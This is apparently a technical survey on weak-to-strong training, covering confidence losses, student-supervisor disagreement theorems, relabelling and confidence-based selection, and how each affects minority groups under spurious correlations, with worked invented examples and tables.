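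The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested that harder situation, with little data, a very strong correlation and the same skew in the validation set. It covered group DRO, deep feature reweighting and several methods based on explanations of a model's predictions, but not XRM, EVaLS or GIC. Most of these methods need group labels, so the researchers ran them once with true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. The study also found that model selection and tuning were unreliable because the validation set had so few minority examples. Better group inference alone wouldn't solve this, since the minority groups would still be too small even if they were labelled correctly.

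## 2023–2026: what a strong student's disagreement with its weak supervisor shows

When a student model disagrees with a label from its weak supervisor, either the student or the supervisor may be wrong. Burns and colleagues' best method on language tasks favours the student by training it partly on its own answers, including those that contradict the weak label.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

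For a task with two classes, let $p(x)$ be the student's probability for class 1 and $p_w(x)$ the supervisor's. Let $\hat p_t(x)$ be the student's answer rounded to 1 if $p(x)$ is above a threshold $t$, and to 0 otherwise. Burns and colleagues minimise

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),p_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),\hat p_t(x)\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy. The first term is ordinary training on weak labels, and the second makes the student more certain of whatever it already predicts. The sum is equivalent to training on a single blended target, $(1-\alpha)\,p_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat p_t(x)$.

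Suppose the supervisor gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.1 of being a waterbird, while the student gives it 0.7, which is above the threshold. Plain training on the weak label has a target of 0.1, so it lowers the student's probability. With $\alpha=0.75$ the target is $0.25\times0.1+0.75\times1=0.775$, so training pushes the student further towards the right answer. But the loss cannot distinguish this case from one where the student also uses the background as a shortcut and gives "waterbird" only 0.3, in which case the target is 0.025 and training makes the student more certain of the wrong answer.

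Over the first fifth of training, Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. They reset the threshold $t$ in every batch so that half of the examples were above it, which suits their tasks because the classes were roughly balanced. For unbalanced classes, they suggest estimating this share from the weak labels. Related losses that reward confidence did badly in their trials when one class was much rarer than the other, as in Waterbirds and CelebA.

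The loss helped most when the student was far more capable than the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered over 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With small students, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight improvement, but it used $\alpha=0.2$. At that weight, the target in the waterbird example can't exceed 0.28, so it always favors the same class as the weak label.

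### How often students copy their supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. After plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if the student repeats some of the supervisor's errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 80%, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of examples, a third of the supervisor's errors.

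The confidence loss reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, mainly on examples that the supervisor got wrong. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they have more capacity to fit them. This copying tends to develop during training. When the gap between the models was large, using true labels instead of weak labels to choose when to stop training recovered about 15 more percentage points of the performance gap under plain fine-tuning, but only about 5 more under the confidence loss.

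A student copies its supervisor's systematic errors more than random ones, as Burns and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment on science questions. They trained the supervisor on some of the fixed features from a mid-sized model and gave the student all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it improved on the supervisor very little. When they instead produced the same error rate by flipping labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. With both kinds of error together, the student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, ending near the accuracy the supervisor had before the random flips.

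In an extreme version of the experiment, the prompt included the weak label, so the student could copy it without effort. Plain fine-tuning then recovered 0.2% of the performance gap on average and the confidence loss recovered 4.6%, compared with about 20% and 80% on the original tasks. A supervisor that labels birds by their backgrounds also makes errors that a student can easily copy.

None of these measurements is broken down by group. Burns and colleagues mention minority groups only when discussing earlier work on biased data, including Just Train Twice. Their results therefore don't show whether the errors that students avoid are spread evenly across groups or occur mostly in the majority.

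The closest later measurement is also an average over all examples. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the same two-class tasks, using the confidence loss. On test examples that the supervisor got wrong but the student's base model got right after training on true labels, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time, so it repeated 28% of the errors it could in principle have avoided. On examples where the supervisor was right and the model trained on true labels was wrong, the student was right only 42.2% of the time and disagreed with a correct label the other 57.8%.

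### Why more disagreement can mean a better student

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Let $f$ be the truth, $g$ the supervisor's prediction and $s$ the prediction of the student trained on $g$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(s-f)^2]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[(g-f)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(g-s)^2],$$

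where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. If the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.30 and its mean squared disagreement with the student is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The supervisor can be any function, but the result makes four assumptions about the task and the student:

- Predictions are numbers and the loss is squared error.
- The set of functions that the student can learn is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. This holds when training fits only a linear last layer, but generally not when it changes the whole network.
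- That set contains the truth.
- The student finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor over the whole data distribution, not just over a finite sample.

The proof starts by writing $g-f$ as $(g-s)+(s-f)$ and expanding the square:

$$\mathbb{E}[(g-f)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(g-s)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(s-f)^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(s-f)].$$

The theorem follows if the last term isn't negative. Imagine moving a small fraction $\tau$ of the way from $s$ towards $f$. Both are in the convex set, so the new point is too, and it can't be closer to $g$ than $s$ is. Therefore

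$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-s-\tau(f-s))^2\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[(g-s)^2].$$

Expanding the left side and cancelling leaves $-2\tau\,\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(f-s)]+\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)^2]\ge0$. Dividing by $\tau$ and letting $\tau\to0$ gives $\mathbb{E}[(g-s)(s-f)]\ge0$, as required. The student is the projection of the supervisor onto a set that contains the truth, and this projection can only reduce the supervisor's error.

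Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples and for students that can only approximate the truth, with extra error terms. These terms aren't always negligible. On a dataset of molecules' affinity for fat, they trained a separate student on the labels from each of eight weak models. Every student's error was higher than its supervisor's error minus their disagreement, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2. Supervisor error minus disagreement was still useful for ranking the students, since the student with the lowest value had the lowest error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy for classification, with an additional error term when the student's set of functions isn't convex.

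Disagreement can match either a gain or a loss in the student's accuracy, depending on which model is better. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles so that the model with the better features did the supervising, disagreement matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same happened without a swap when there was little pretraining data, because the smaller, supervising network then learned the better features. Network size is therefore not a reliable guide to whether disagreement reflects a gain or a loss.

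### Why the average does not locate the errors

Even where the theorem holds, it concerns an average over all the data. The student can improve overall while getting worse on a minority group, because the proof only requires the cross term to be non-negative in total.

We can conclude little from the average, as an invented example shows. A supervisor predicts 1 for every majority example and 0 for every minority example, and minority examples make up 5% of the data. The student can learn only a single number for all examples, so the best fit is 0.95. The theorem's assumptions hold whether the true value is 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere.

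| | Truth is 0 | Truth is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's mean squared error | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Student's mean squared error | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| Gain | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Mean squared disagreement | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Supervisor's error on a minority example | 0 | 1 |
| Student's error on a minority example | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The predictions, the disagreement and the gain are the same in both worlds, and minority examples account for 95% of the squared disagreement. A flag based on disagreement would find the minority perfectly. But in the first world the weak labels on those examples are exactly right and the student is far off, while in the second the reverse is true.

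### A worked case: 10,000 examples with weak labels

The next case is also invented, but it resembles the classification tasks in the rest of this literature. There are two classes and 10,000 examples, 500 of them from minority groups. The supervisor is right on 97% of the majority and 40% of the minority, and the student on 98% and 80%. Within each group, their errors are independent. This gives the following counts, rounded to whole examples:

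| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,031 | 160 |
| Supervisor wrong, student right | 279 | 240 |
| Supervisor right, student wrong | 184 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 60 |

The two models disagree on the middle two rows, about 744 examples. Of these, 280 are minority examples, so precision is about 38%, recall is 56% and enrichment is about 7.5. The disagreement set is comparable as a detector to the error set on Waterbirds.

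Just Train Twice repeats flagged examples in training, which breaks the shortcut when the labels are true. With the weak labels here, the same step teaches the shortcut, because about 86% of the flagged minority examples (240 of 280) are labeled wrong. If training repeats every flagged example ten times, the share of minority labels that are wrong rises from 60% to 81% (2,460 of 3,020 copies).

Dropping the flagged examples raises the share of correct labels in the minority from 40% to 73%, but leaves only 220 minority examples, or 2.4% of the remaining data. Replacing each flagged label with the student's answer corrects 240 minority labels and makes 40 correct ones wrong. But with only two classes, every example then has the label the student already predicts, so a copy of the student trained on these labels has little new to learn. Buying true labels for all 744 flagged examples, which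 is how SELF uses its flags, would repair 519 of the supervisor's 585 errors without anyone having to guess which model was right.

All of this assumes that the student's errors are independent of the supervisor's. If the student instead copies 270 of the supervisor's 300 minority errors and adds 10 of its own, with results on the majority unchanged, the two models disagree on only 40 minority examples. Recall falls to 8% and precision to about 8%, barely above the minority's 5% share of the data. Getting true labels for every flagged example would correct only 30 of the 300 minority errors. The student would still look successful because its overall accuracy is 95.3%, compared with the supervisor's 94.2%.

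Overall accuracy hides the difference between the two versions, but a measure of similarity between models can reveal it. Goel and colleagues build theirs on the form

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their errors were independent, given their accuracies. Over all 10,000 examples, $\kappa$ is about 0.12 in the first version and 0.50 in the second. (It is above zero in the first because both models do worse on the minority.) Computing it takes enough true labels to estimate each model's accuracy, but no group annotations. A high value is only a warning, since the shared errors could just as well be on hard majority examples.

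Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from training when they had been less similar to their supervisors beforehand. The correlation between similarity and gain was $-0.85$, or $-0.35$ after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. They also found that, among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. This second main result is less encouraging for methods based on disagreement.

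*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, including two models with no publicly stated connection that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Other pairs overlap far less. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one is wrong. For four pairs on a set of difficult science questions, the share ranged from 2% to 47%. For the minority in the worked case, it is 18% with independent errors and 87% with copied ones. Training one model on the other's labels should increase the overlap. These studies didn't do this or separate out minority groups, so they don't show whether independent or copied errors are closer to practice.

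### Two worlds that unlabelled data cannot tell apart

Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, in general, no amount of unlabelled data can reveal whether to trust the student or the supervisor. Their example uses three independent coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to $1$ or $-1$. The supervisor predicts $2u+z+v$. The student has access only to $u$ and $z$, so the closest it can get to the supervisor's prediction is $2u+z$. The truth is either $\tfrac12u+v$ or its negative.

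| | Truth is $\tfrac12u+v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac12u-v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's mean squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's mean squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |
| Mean squared disagreement | 1 | 1 |

The inputs, the weak labels and the student's predictions are identical in the two worlds, and in both, the two models differ by exactly 1 on every example. In the first world, the part of the weak label that the student failed to learn was correct, and training on weak labels made things worse. In the second, that part was an error, and leaving it out helped. Any procedure that uses no true labels therefore gets the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

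Charikar and colleagues' theorem would promise a gain of at least 1 here. It doesn't apply, because the truth depends on $v$ and so lies outside what the student can learn. For a student that projects the supervisor's labels onto a fixed set of features, Li and Cai give the exact gain as

$$\mathbb{E}[(g-s)^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(g-s)].$$

Unlabelled data are enough to compute the first term. The second term is twice the average product of the truth and the disagreement. This term is zero if the student can represent the truth and unknown otherwise. In the example, it is 2 in one world and −2 in the other.

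The missing information is therefore a single number, which a modest sample of true labels can estimate. In the coin-flip example, one correct label is enough, because the two possible truths have opposite signs everywhere. Li and Cai also simulated the harder problem of getting the signs of many gains all correct with 90% probability. This took about 100 labels when all the gains depended on the same unknown average, and 175 to 749 when they depended on 2 to 256 independent averages.

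Disagreement alone therefore can't establish whether a flagged label is wrong. Deciding whether to upweight, drop or relabel the example requires either some true labels or an assumption, such as that the student can represent the truth. XRM had a similar limit with true labels, since someone had to know that the easy feature was the wrong one.

Li and Cai don't consider groups, and their theorem puts no limit on precision or recall, so the result doesn't show that disagreement is bad at finding minority examples. In the invented example with a constant student, the flag found the whole minority in both worlds, and only the meaning of the flag changed. The theory covers only squared loss and students whose predictions are a linear function of their training labels, and all the experiments use synthetic data.

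Adding more supervisors doesn't remove the problem. Li and Cai show that disagreements among supervisors determine how each one's error differs from the average error, but not the average error itself. If every supervisor labels birds by the background, they all make the same errors on waterbirds on land, so comparing their labels doesn't reveal those errors.

The choice of which examples get true labels also matters, because a random sample may contain too few minority examples to be useful. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so 100 images drawn at random have a 31% chance of including none. In the worked case, labeling 100 random examples would cover about 5 minority examples, and labeling 100 flagged examples would cover about 38. If the student copies the supervisor's errors, the flagged sample would cover only 8. A flagged sample also never includes examples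 on which both models make the same mistake, so it seems sensible to label some examples where the models agree.

### True labels from a related task

If true labels for a task are unavailable, labels for a similar one may help. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer was correct. They fitted it on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, then used it to select weak labels on five other sets. A 13-billion-parameter student trained on labels selected from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor averaged 80.9% accuracy, compared with 81.2% after training on true labels. Selecting questions on which two weak supervisors agreed gave 76.7%, and selecting at random gave 74.7%. They argue that agreement and confidence are weak signals because relying on them often means trusting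 confident errors. Their predictor became less reliable when they moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

A filter of this kind improves the labels, but it discards minority examples whose labels are wrong. In the worked case, a perfect filter would keep only the correctly labeled examples, 9,215 from the majority and 200 from the minority, so the minority's share would fall from 5% to 2.1%. Keeping the other 300 minority examples requires relabeling them.

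### Relabelling by the student

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, have the student do the relabelling. They worked on maths problems, in two stages:

1. The supervisor answers each question ten times, reasoning step by step. Its label is the most common answer, and its confidence is the share of the ten attempts that gave that answer.
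2. Questions above a confidence threshold form the first training set, and the strong model trains on them.
3. The trained student answers the discarded questions several times each. Those on which its own answers are consistent enough form a second set, with the student's answers as labels.
4. The original strong model trains again from the start on both sets together.

The aim is to undo a side effect of filtering. As Shi and colleagues raised the threshold in the first stage, the labels became more accurate, but the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. The share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Beyond a certain point, stricter filtering made the student worse. Burns and colleagues had also found that keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate,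 but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

The table gives accuracy at the best thresholds on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and MATH (harder). The supervisor and ceiling accuracies for DeepSeek on GSM8K are calculated from the reported shares of the gap recovered.

| | Supervisor | All weak labels | After first stage | After relabelling | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
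| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 19.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first stage. Relabelling adds between 0.6 and 1.8 points, and on MATH the gains amount to three or four of the 500 test questions. A larger test of 5,000 MATH questions gives better evidence that relabelling helps, with the best DeepSeek student rising from 20.0% to 21.3%. Relabelling helped more when the first filter was too strict. With a threshold of 50%, it raised accuracy from 16.8% to as much as 20.5%, which suggests that the student recovered useful questions the filter had discarded.

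The student's answers also need filtering. When Shi and colleagues returned all of the discarded questions with the student's unfiltered answers, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1.2 points at three of four thresholds and stayed the same at the fourth. With the filter, accuracy rose at all four thresholds.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) instead predicts which questions the strong model can answer, uses that model's own answers for those, and keeps the weak labels for the rest. There are theoretical reasons not to expect too much from either approach. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a setting where both the original training data and the weak labels are biased, and finds that neither training on the weak labels nor refining them reliably recovers the true function.

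The two-stage method's main weakness for minority groups is how it chooses what to relabel. It discards a question when the supervisor is unsure, not when the student disagrees. That works for maths, where a supervisor that can't solve a problem tends to give different wrong answers across attempts. But a supervisor that relies on a shortcut can be consistently wrong. The background-only classifier would call a waterbird on land a landbird every time, so the wrong label would pass the first filter and the student would train on it.

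Selecting examples by disagreement instead would catch such a label, unless the student had already copied the error. The confidence loss applies a soft version of this to every example. Liu, Dong and Lei later compared that loss with high-confidence selection on data with a known spurious correlation.

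## 2025–2026: selecting by student confidence when weak labels carry a spurious correlation

Liu, Dong and Lei (September 2025, later accepted at ICLR 2026) found that training a student only on the examples it was most certain about helped minority groups when the weak labels came from a supervisor trained on skewed data. This is surprising because a student that has picked up a shortcut should be most certain on examples where the shortcut holds. Their study is the most direct test of weak-to-strong training on data with a known spurious correlation.

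### Supervisors, students and four image datasets

Liu, Dong and Lei used five pretrained image models: ResNet-18, CLIP ViT-B/32, ConvNeXt-L, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and MAE ViT-B/16. They froze each model's feature extractor and trained only the final layer. In each of the ten possible pairs, the model that was less accurate on the dataset was the supervisor. A student with frozen features can't change them to copy the supervisor's mistakes, so the results may not apply to fine-tuning a whole network.

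| | Label | Spurious feature | Minority share, skewed training set | Images in balanced training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 5% | 7,216 |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | 0.5% | 3,160 |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% | 4,000 |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background | 0% | 3,240 |

They made BG-COCO themselves by combining cats and dogs from one photo collection with scenes from another. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group, so they report only average accuracy for it. All the test sets are group-balanced, so minority images count for half of the average accuracy.

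The study focuses on two settings. In one, the supervisor trains on the skewed set and labels the balanced set for the student, so the supervisor is biased but the student's images are not. In the other, the supervisor trains on balanced data and labels the skewed set.

### More minority examples can make a student worse

Before trying any selection, Liu, Dong and Lei varied the minority share of the unlabelled data and measured the student's gain, which is its accuracy minus the supervisor's. With a balanced supervisor, raising the minority share increased the average accuracy gain for all ten supervisor-student pairs on Waterbirds and BFFHQ, nine on BG-COCO and seven on ImageNet-9.

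With a biased supervisor, raising the minority share from its original level to a half usually had the opposite effect. The gain in average accuracy shrank for seven to nine of the ten pairs, depending on the dataset, and the gain in worst-group accuracy shrank for seven or eight. The supervisor stayed the same throughout, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student. This contrasts with training on true labels, where balancing the groups is one of the most reliable remedies for a shortcut.

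Their theory offers an explanation. It describes a regression task in which the label is a linear function of the core features plus noise. Each example also has a group feature, whose average differs between the majority and the minority. The two models represent this feature in their own ways. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data and $\eta_u$ its share of the unlabelled data. If the two representations of the group feature have nothing in common, the spurious correlation adds to the student's error in proportion to

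$$(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\,\frac{\|\mu_T\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2},$$

where $\|\mu_T\|$ is the distance between the two groups' averages in the supervisor's representation and $\sigma_\xi$ is the spread within a group.

The squared gap arises because a fitted line's expected squared error grows with the squared distance from the centre of its training data. Likewise, the supervisor's labels are most reliable for a mix of groups like the one it trained on. A student that lacks the supervisor's group feature can't reproduce how the supervisor's errors vary between groups, so it learns their average over the unlabelled data. That average error is larger when the mix of groups in the unlabelled data is further from the supervisor's training mix.

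With shares of 0.05 and 0.5, the squared gap is 0.2025. Cutting the unlabelled share from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces it to 0.0025, or one eighty-first as much. The theorem gives the supervisor a similar term, $(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2$, where $\eta_t$ is the minority's share of the test data. This allows a comparison by group for a supervisor trained with a 5% minority:

| Squared gap when tested on | Supervisor | Student, unlabelled share 0.5 | Student, unlabelled share 0.1 |
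|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 0.0025 | 0.2025 | 0.0025 |
| Both groups equally | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.0025 |
| Minority only | 0.9025 | 0.2025 | 0.0025 |

The student with balanced data is much better than its supervisor on the minority and much worse on the majority. Liu, Dong and Lei point out that this student is fair, because its error is equal in both groups, even though the supervisor's bias still harms it. The theorem therefore predicts a gain from weak-to-strong training in this setting, but a smaller one than is possible. It predicts failure in some other cases. For example, if the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's data but 10% of the unlabelled data, and the supervisor's representation separates the groups widely enough, the student ends up worse than its supervisor.

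The squared gap is zero when both datasets have the same mix, as they usually would if they came from the same source. In the experiments with a biased supervisor, the average gain across pairs was positive on all four datasets when the mixes matched.

The best mix of groups also depends on how similar the models are. In a simulation where the minority share of the supervisor's training data was 0.1 and the models' representations partly overlapped, the best minority share for the unlabelled data rose from 0.10 to 0.34 as the student's features separated the groups more strongly. Filtering out minority examples would then remove too many.

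A more basic limit is that the theory assumes all of the supervisor's errors come from noise in a limited number of labels. Given enough labels, this supervisor would learn the true function whatever its minority share. A supervisor that classifies birds by their backgrounds makes a different kind of error, which the theorem doesn't describe.

### Enhanced-W2S

If the gap in minority share does harm, a student with a biased supervisor should benefit from seeing fewer minority examples. Liu, Dong and Lei try to arrange this without group annotations. They call their method Enhanced-W2S (W2S is short for weak-to-strong):

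1. Fine-tune the student on all the weak labels in the ordinary way.
2. Compute the entropy of the student's prediction for each unlabelled example, and keep the fraction $p$ with the lowest entropy.
3. Retrain the student on the examples kept, still using the weak labels, with generalized cross-entropy as the loss.

Learning from Failure used this loss to make a network more biased, but here it limits the influence of wrong labels. The gradient multiplier is again $p_y^{\,q}$, where $p_y$ is now the student's probability for the weak label.

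Four invented waterbirds show how the two parts interact, with $q=0.7$. Entropy for two classes ranges from 0 to 0.69.

| Background | Weak label | Student: "waterbird" | Entropy | Gradient multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Waterbird | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| Land | Landbird | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Land | Landbird | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Land | Landbird | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.97 |

If the entropy cut-off is 0.3, the method drops the second bird and keeps the other three. On the third bird, the student confidently disagrees with the weak label and is right. The method keeps this bird because entropy doesn't depend on the label, but the loss then reduces its influence to about an eighth. On the last bird, the student has confidently copied the supervisor's mistake, and the wrong label gets almost full weight.

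Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples whose labels a model gets wrong, while Enhanced-W2S gives them less. Neither step of Enhanced-W2S can correct a mistake that the student shares with its supervisor.

### The confident examples are nearly all from the majority

Liu, Dong and Lei plotted the student's entropy after the first round of training with a biased supervisor and balanced unlabelled data, using two pairs of models on Waterbirds, BFFHQ and BG-COCO. The low-entropy examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and both the supervisor and the student nearly always classified them correctly. Selecting high-confidence examples therefore excludes most minority examples, but worst-group accuracy still rose.

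The balanced dataset limits how far this filtering can go. Half of the images are from the majority, so a subset with 40% of the data could consist entirely of majority images, while a subset with 60% must be at least one sixth minority. The squared gap would be 0.0025 in the first case and at least 0.0136 in the second, compared with 0.2025 for the full set. These values are only rough guides, because the theorem covers regression with random sampling within each group, while the real task is classification and confident examples aren't a random sample of their group.

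Student uncertainty can also flag minority examples. In the extreme case, on balanced data, the most confident 40% of images all come from the majority group. The discarded 60% then contain every minority image, and 83% of the discarded images are minority examples (the precision). This is an enrichment of 1.67, out of a possible 2. The actual figures are unknown because the study shows density plots without counts.

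Research with true labels supports the link between uncertainty and minority groups. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied methods that choose a small training subset. They ranked examples by the entropy of a trained model's predictions and measured how well the ranking separated minority from majority examples. The ranking did substantially better than chance on all five datasets in that comparison.

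Ranking examples by how unusual their features are did much worse on realistic data. On UrbanCars, ranking images by their distance from the class average scored 5.2% average precision, compared with 5.0% for chance. This suggests that the useful signal comes from a model's predictions and not just from an image being atypical.

Dharmasiri and colleagues treat the link as a danger, because choosing examples by entropy can exclude whole groups. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) addresses the same problem. Its method trains a model to predict the spurious feature and then learns from the model's confident predictions. The paper notes that majority examples often reach high confidence much sooner, because they supply more of the training updates. The method therefore sets a separate confidence threshold for each inferred group, so that every group contributes the same number of examples. This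 approach is the opposite of Enhanced-W2S's and requires a set of examples with group labels.

### When confident predictions are wrong

Examples selected for high confidence can still be mislabelled. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that make a prediction only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. They trained ordinary models with true labels on five datasets. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five, but the worst-performing groups had disproportionately many confident mistakes.

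On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell as the confidence threshold rose, so the more confident the model was about a photograph from that group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On Waterbirds, the effect was mixed. On MultiNLI, when the model answered only the half of the examples it was most confident about, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

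The margin helps explain why. It is the model's confidence when the model is right, and minus its confidence when the model is wrong. Jones and colleagues measure confidence as half the log-odds of the predicted class, so a confidence of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88. If margins in a group follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is right on 69% of the group and on 82% of the examples where its confidence is above 1. If the mean is −0.5 instead, it is right on 31% of the group and on 18% of the confident examples. Selecting confident examples therefore raises measured accuracy for a group the model mostly gets right and lowers it for a group the model mostly gets wrong.

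This is consistent with the entropy plots. If minority examples make up 2% of a confident subset and half of them have wrong labels, 99% of the subset can still be correctly labelled. But half of the minority labels the student trains on in the second round would be wrong. The plots also come from students with frozen features, whereas Jones and colleagues trained standard networks. Training the whole network may produce more confident mistakes, although neither study tests this.

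### Why dropping minority examples could help

A subset of only majority images has a perfect correlation between bird and background, so a student trained on it should learn the shortcut. Training on this subset can still be better than training on the full set if the weak labels on minority images are inaccurate enough.

Suppose, as in the invented case of 10,000 examples, that the supervisor labels 97% of majority images and 40% of minority images correctly. On a balanced dataset, the bird predicts the weak label 68.5% of the time, the average of 97% and 40%. The background predicts it 78.5% of the time, because it also matches the label on the 60% of minority images that the supervisor gets wrong. A student trained on this data can therefore fit the labels better by using the background than by using the bird. With the minority images removed, both features predict the label 97% of the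 time, so neither fits the labels better.

| Supervisor's accuracy on the minority | Bird predicts label | Background predicts label |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| 60% | 78.5% | 68.5% |
| Minority removed | 97% | 97% |

If the supervisor were right on 60% of minority images, their labels would match the bird more often than the background, and removing those images would discard useful evidence. The case against removal is stronger with true labels, since on a balanced dataset the bird matches the label every time and the background only half the time. This calculation is simplified, because a classifier can combine features instead of choosing one, but it suggests that dropping minority examples should help most when the supervisor is usually wrong about them. Liu, Dong and Lei don't break down their results by the supervisor's accuracy on the minority, so this remains untested.

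Their experiments also don't separate the effect of having fewer minority images from that of having fewer wrong labels. At the error rates above, 31.5% of the labels in the balanced set are wrong, compared with 3% among majority images. A more informative experiment would remove only the wrongly labelled minority images. If label errors were the problem, the student should then do even better, because the remaining minority images would break the correlation.

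### Gains and ablations

For the main comparison, Liu, Dong and Lei kept only the pairs in which the same model was stronger in both settings. This left seven to ten pairs per dataset and 70 comparisons in total. Enhanced-W2S had higher average accuracy than plain weak-to-strong training in 67 of them. In the other three, it did worse by 1.4% to 3.5%, and each involved a biased supervisor and a pair that included the MAE model.

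Across both settings, the mean relative improvement in worst-group accuracy was 21.14% on Waterbirds, 3.81% on BFFHQ and 7.73% on BG-COCO. These are percentages of the starting accuracy, so a rise from 40% to 50% counts as 25%. Separating the settings gives a less even picture:

| Mean relative improvement | Average accuracy, biased supervisor | Average accuracy, balanced supervisor | Worst group, biased supervisor | Worst group, balanced supervisor |
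|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.7% | 6.3% | 32.2% | 10.1% |
| BFFHQ | 3.1% | 5.5% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| BG-COCO | 4.5% | 10.5% | 3.7% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.2% | 12.2% | – | – |

With a biased supervisor, the worst-group gain is large only on Waterbirds. On the other two datasets it is less than 4%, and the gains are larger with a balanced supervisor.

The squared gap can't explain the gains with a balanced supervisor. In that setting, the unlabelled data already have too few minority examples, and removing the remaining ones would increase the squared gap from 0.2025 to 0.25 on Waterbirds. Liu, Dong and Lei suggest that all the relevant features are clear in confident examples, which keeps the student from depending on any single feature. Their entropy plots cover only the biased supervisor, so they don't show which groups the method kept with the balanced one.

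They also removed each part of the method in turn. The table shows how many percentage points worst-group accuracy fell each time.

| | Waterbirds | BFFHQ | BG-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased supervisor, no selection | 8.6 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Biased supervisor, ordinary cross-entropy | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Balanced supervisor, no selection | 3.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Balanced supervisor, ordinary cross-entropy | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

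Selection matters two to four times as much as the loss when the supervisor is biased, but the loss matters more on two of the three datasets when the supervisor is balanced. This is consistent with selection having an extra benefit under a biased supervisor, but it doesn't establish that the benefit comes from dropping minority examples. A more direct test would compare the chosen subset with an equally confident one that kept the original mix of groups.

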